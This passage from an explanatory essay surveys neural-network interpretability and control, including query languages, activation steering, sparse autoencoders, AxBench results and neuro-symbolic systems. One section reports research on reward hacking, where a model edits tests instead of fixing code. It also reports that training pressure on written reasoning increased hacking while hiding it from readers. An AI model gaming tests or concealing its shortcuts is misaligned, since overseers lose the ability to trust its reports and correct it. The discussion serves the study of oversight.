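Grohe (2026), in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, writes a query that finds useless connections, which a user could delete without changing the output for a given input. In the loan network with x = 2, the second neuron computes ReLU(2 − 3) = 0. Deleting either its incoming or its outgoing connection leaves the score at 0.5, so both are useless for this applicant. Deleting either connection of the first neuron would lower the score to 0. This explanation is faithful because it describes what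 happens when part of the actual computation is removed, but it would be much harder to read in a network with millions of unnamed neurons.

The black-box language can't count neurons, and the white-box language can't range over all real numbers. But Grohe and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, the white-box language can express every black-box query that uses only linear arithmetic, a result they summarise as "SQL can verify neural networks."

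The white-box language can also express integrals, which the black-box language can't. In the loan network, a query can read from the weights that the neurons switch on at x = 1 and x = 3. The score follows a straight line between these points, so the query can add up the areas under the lines. The total area from x = 0 to x = 3 is 1, so the average score is one third.

These queries work only if the user knows how many layers the network has. Otherwise, the only white-box queries that depend purely on the network's function are trivial and give the same answer for every network. Grohe explains that a formula can inspect only a limited neighbourhood in the graph, but a long chain of connections can replace any single connection without changing what the network computes. Grohe also discusses a version of the language with recursion, but some questions remain hard in any language. Deciding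 whether a single-input network ever produces a nonzero output is NP-complete when the depth is unlimited.

Grohe and colleagues regard the black-box language mainly as a benchmark for what other query languages should express, because the algorithms for answering its queries are "notoriously complex". Both languages would also work on the digit classifier inside DeepProbLog, so they give end-to-end networks no advantage. But with them, people can query a network in unplanned ways without a logic program around it.

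### Finding a concept and changing it

Training a linear probe, the kind of simple classifier that Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used to detect stripes, can show which internal numbers correspond to a concept such as "baseball". Formal queries don't reveal this. An even simpler method is to average the network's internal numbers over texts that contain the concept and subtract the average over texts that don't. The difference is a direction, and moving the internal numbers along it while the network runs, called activation steering, should bring the concept into the output.

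Researchers can look for concepts without labeled examples by using a sparse autoencoder. This second network converts the internal numbers into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the original numbers from the list. If a feature is active mostly in texts about baseball, people or language models can then name it "baseball". A user can steer the first network by setting the feature to a high value or adding its direction to the internal numbers.

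*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with simple baselines on the language model Gemma 2, in versions with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. It used 500 concepts for each setting. Another language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, which cost less than a cent per concept.

In the detection test, each method had to tell texts with the concept from texts without it, including some that used a related word in another sense. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its response. A language model graded each response from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

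score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A single 0 makes the whole score 0, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores 0. For detection, the table gives ROC-AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
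| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting means asking a language model whether the concept is present, or instructing it to include the concept. LoRA is a form of further training that adjusts relatively few parameters. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' method, which learns one direction for both detecting and steering.

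The probes detected concepts almost as well as any method but were among the worst at steering, so a direction that can be used to detect a concept may have little effect on what the network does next. Wu and colleagues also used labelled examples to choose better features from the sparse autoencoders. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell slightly.

Even the good detection scores are weak evidence about how the network works, because a classifier that only counted the words in each text, without looking inside the network, scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues note that this classifier picks up on statistical quirks of texts written by language models. The probes may have benefited from the same quirks.

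Prompting steered the models best, and its lead was wider on the larger model. It scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, where ReFT-r1 scored at most 0.63. Stronger steering also made every activation method worse at following the instruction. For example, a user who turns up "baseball" gets an answer that is more about baseball but less useful.

### Better names for features

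Some of the poor results for sparse autoencoders came from badly named features. AxBench used names from an automatic process that tended to describe single words rather than broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead matched features to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They named a feature "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and inactive in most other posts. They ignored tags with few examples, filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

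With these names, steering the larger Gemma model worked about as well for several of the forums as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still worked better. The names still worked when Jørgensen and Hansen removed the filter for features likely to affect the output, which made only a modest difference. This is encouraging because a feature's name then predicts both when the feature is active and what happens when someone increases its activation. Few neuro-symbolic systems have been tested on both.

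However, their method selects the concepts that the autoencoder represents well. A user who wants to control a particular concept may find no suitable feature, because the features aren't guaranteed to cover everything the network has learned. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and recommend it more for research than for products.

Another weakness of prompting and steering is that they only encourage compliance, whereas DeepProbLog's rules enforce it. Wu and colleagues mention jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a model's instructions or training. However, people can use a prompt to name almost any concept they can describe, without adding a new output, labels or rules.

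### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this reasoning without special tools, and it can reveal behaviour that isn't visible in the final answer. For example, a model asked to fix a program might write that it will change the tests instead of fixing the fault. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns the reward in training without doing the task.

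Written reasoning is useful evidence only if the model mentions its shortcuts, and training can stop it from doing so. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that applied training pressure directly to the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

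Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start and mentioned 89 of the hacks in its reasoning. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, of which it would mention 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would be misled into concluding that hacking had fallen by about a tenth, when it had risen by about a quarter.

In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning was the cause. It is one small run, so it shows that training can have this effect but not how often.

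Some models are also unusually good at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on CoTControl, a benchmark for this ability, than all the models current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A high score makes a model's written reasoning weaker evidence, though it doesn't mean the model hides anything.

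DeepProbLog calculates its answer from the proofs it lists, so it can't list one set and use another. A language model's answer isn't guaranteed to depend on the reasoning written before it. But training can make readable explanations less reliable in both kinds of system, for example through reasoning shortcuts in DeepProbLog.

### The difference in scale

Most measured results for neuro-symbolic systems come from handwritten digits, small knowledge graphs and simplified driving tasks. DeepProbLog's digit network has tens of thousands of parameters, and the dashcam task BDD-OIA has 21 concepts. By contrast, the smaller model in AxBench has about 2 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues released learned directions for 16,000 concepts. The strongest general models are much larger networks.

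Neuro-symbolic systems offer real guarantees, but researchers have mostly demonstrated them on tasks where a person could write down every rule and concept. Methods for querying and steering end-to-end networks cover far more concepts, but the control they give is partial and sometimes damages the output.

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that larger networks won't be enough. They point out that purely neural models need a lot of data, don't easily absorb expert knowledge, can violate constraints and do badly on unfamiliar inputs. The point about constraints holds for a network of any size, since a model that assigns probabilities to outputs may still choose a forbidden one. Their claim that language models reason unreliably is weaker, because it rests partly on tests from 2022 and models have improved a lot since. They don't present neuro-symbolic AI as a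 complete solution, and they acknowledge that a network may break a rule it was trained on or learn something its developers didn't intend.

A fair test would compare neuro-symbolic and end-to-end systems on the same task and report accuracy, cost and degree of control together. No published experiment appears to do this with a current large model. The closest is the traffic simulation by Bortolotti and colleagues, in which the CLIP-based network performed best on the ambulance rules, but the neuro-symbolic systems didn't have the same pretraining.

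### Large models inside logic programs

Developers can combine a large network with explicit rules. Vieira, a programming language that extends Scallop, lets them use pretrained models as predicates in a logic program. For instance, a programmer can declare a relation between mountains and their heights and give a language model the template "The height of … is … metres." The program supplies the mountain, the model fills in the height, and ordinary rules can then compare or filter the results.

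This replaces DeepProbLog's small classifier with a model already trained on many subjects, so nobody has to train a concept extractor. But the programmer still marks which argument is given, as in SLASH, and the relation runs only in that direction. The rules are as readable as before, but the model behind the predicate is far larger and harder to inspect. If the model gets a height wrong, the rules will still use the wrong number.

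### Language models that write the logic

The network can also write the logic itself. In Logic-LM, which Belle and Marcus describe, a language model translates an English question into logical formulas, and a separate program called a solver works out the answer. An extension for ChatGPT similarly turned factual questions, such as how far Chicago is from Tokyo, into queries for Wolfram Alpha. That system computes answers from stored data, so the language model didn't have to produce them itself.

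The user can read the formulas and see exactly which question the solver answered. This matters because the translation can go wrong. Suppose the text states that only members may vote, and that Ann is a member. The correct rule is

```
member(X) :- may_vote(X).
```

A model that reverses it writes

```
may_vote(X) :- member(X).
```

The solver will then derive that Ann may vote, which doesn't follow from the text. Every step after the translation is correct, so checking the solver's work won't reveal the mistake, but reading the one-line rule might. Mättas and colleagues list the risk of invalid formulas, queries and programs among the recurring trade-offs of neuro-symbolic systems, along with extra computation and guarantees that cover only part of the system.

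Solvers also make this kind of language model easier to control. A user can correct the reversed rule and run the solver again, and the new answer will follow from the corrected rule. But the correction applies only to that formula. The model may make the same mistake with the next text, and the formulas don't show why it made the mistake in the first place.

### Computer-checked proofs

This division of labour is strictest in mathematics. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, combines a language model with a symbolic deduction engine. In the later AlphaProof, a language model guides a search for proofs that the Lean checker will accept.

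Two even numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, so their sum is 2(m + n), which is also even. A checker can confirm each step of this proof without any information about where it came from. The result is equally certain whether the network recalled the proof from a textbook or found it after a thousand failed attempts.

Because the checker verifies the proof, a user can rely on the theorem without understanding or trusting the model that proved it. This gives the user a strong form of control but almost no interpretability. The proof shows why the theorem is true, but not how the network found the proof or what it will do with the next problem.

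A proof checker also needs a formal statement, and if someone formalises the wrong theorem, a valid proof of it won't answer the original question. Mathematicians can usually inspect the statement and correct it, because terms like "even number" have exact definitions. No proof checker can certify that a network has recognised a pedestrian, because "pedestrian" has no such definition.
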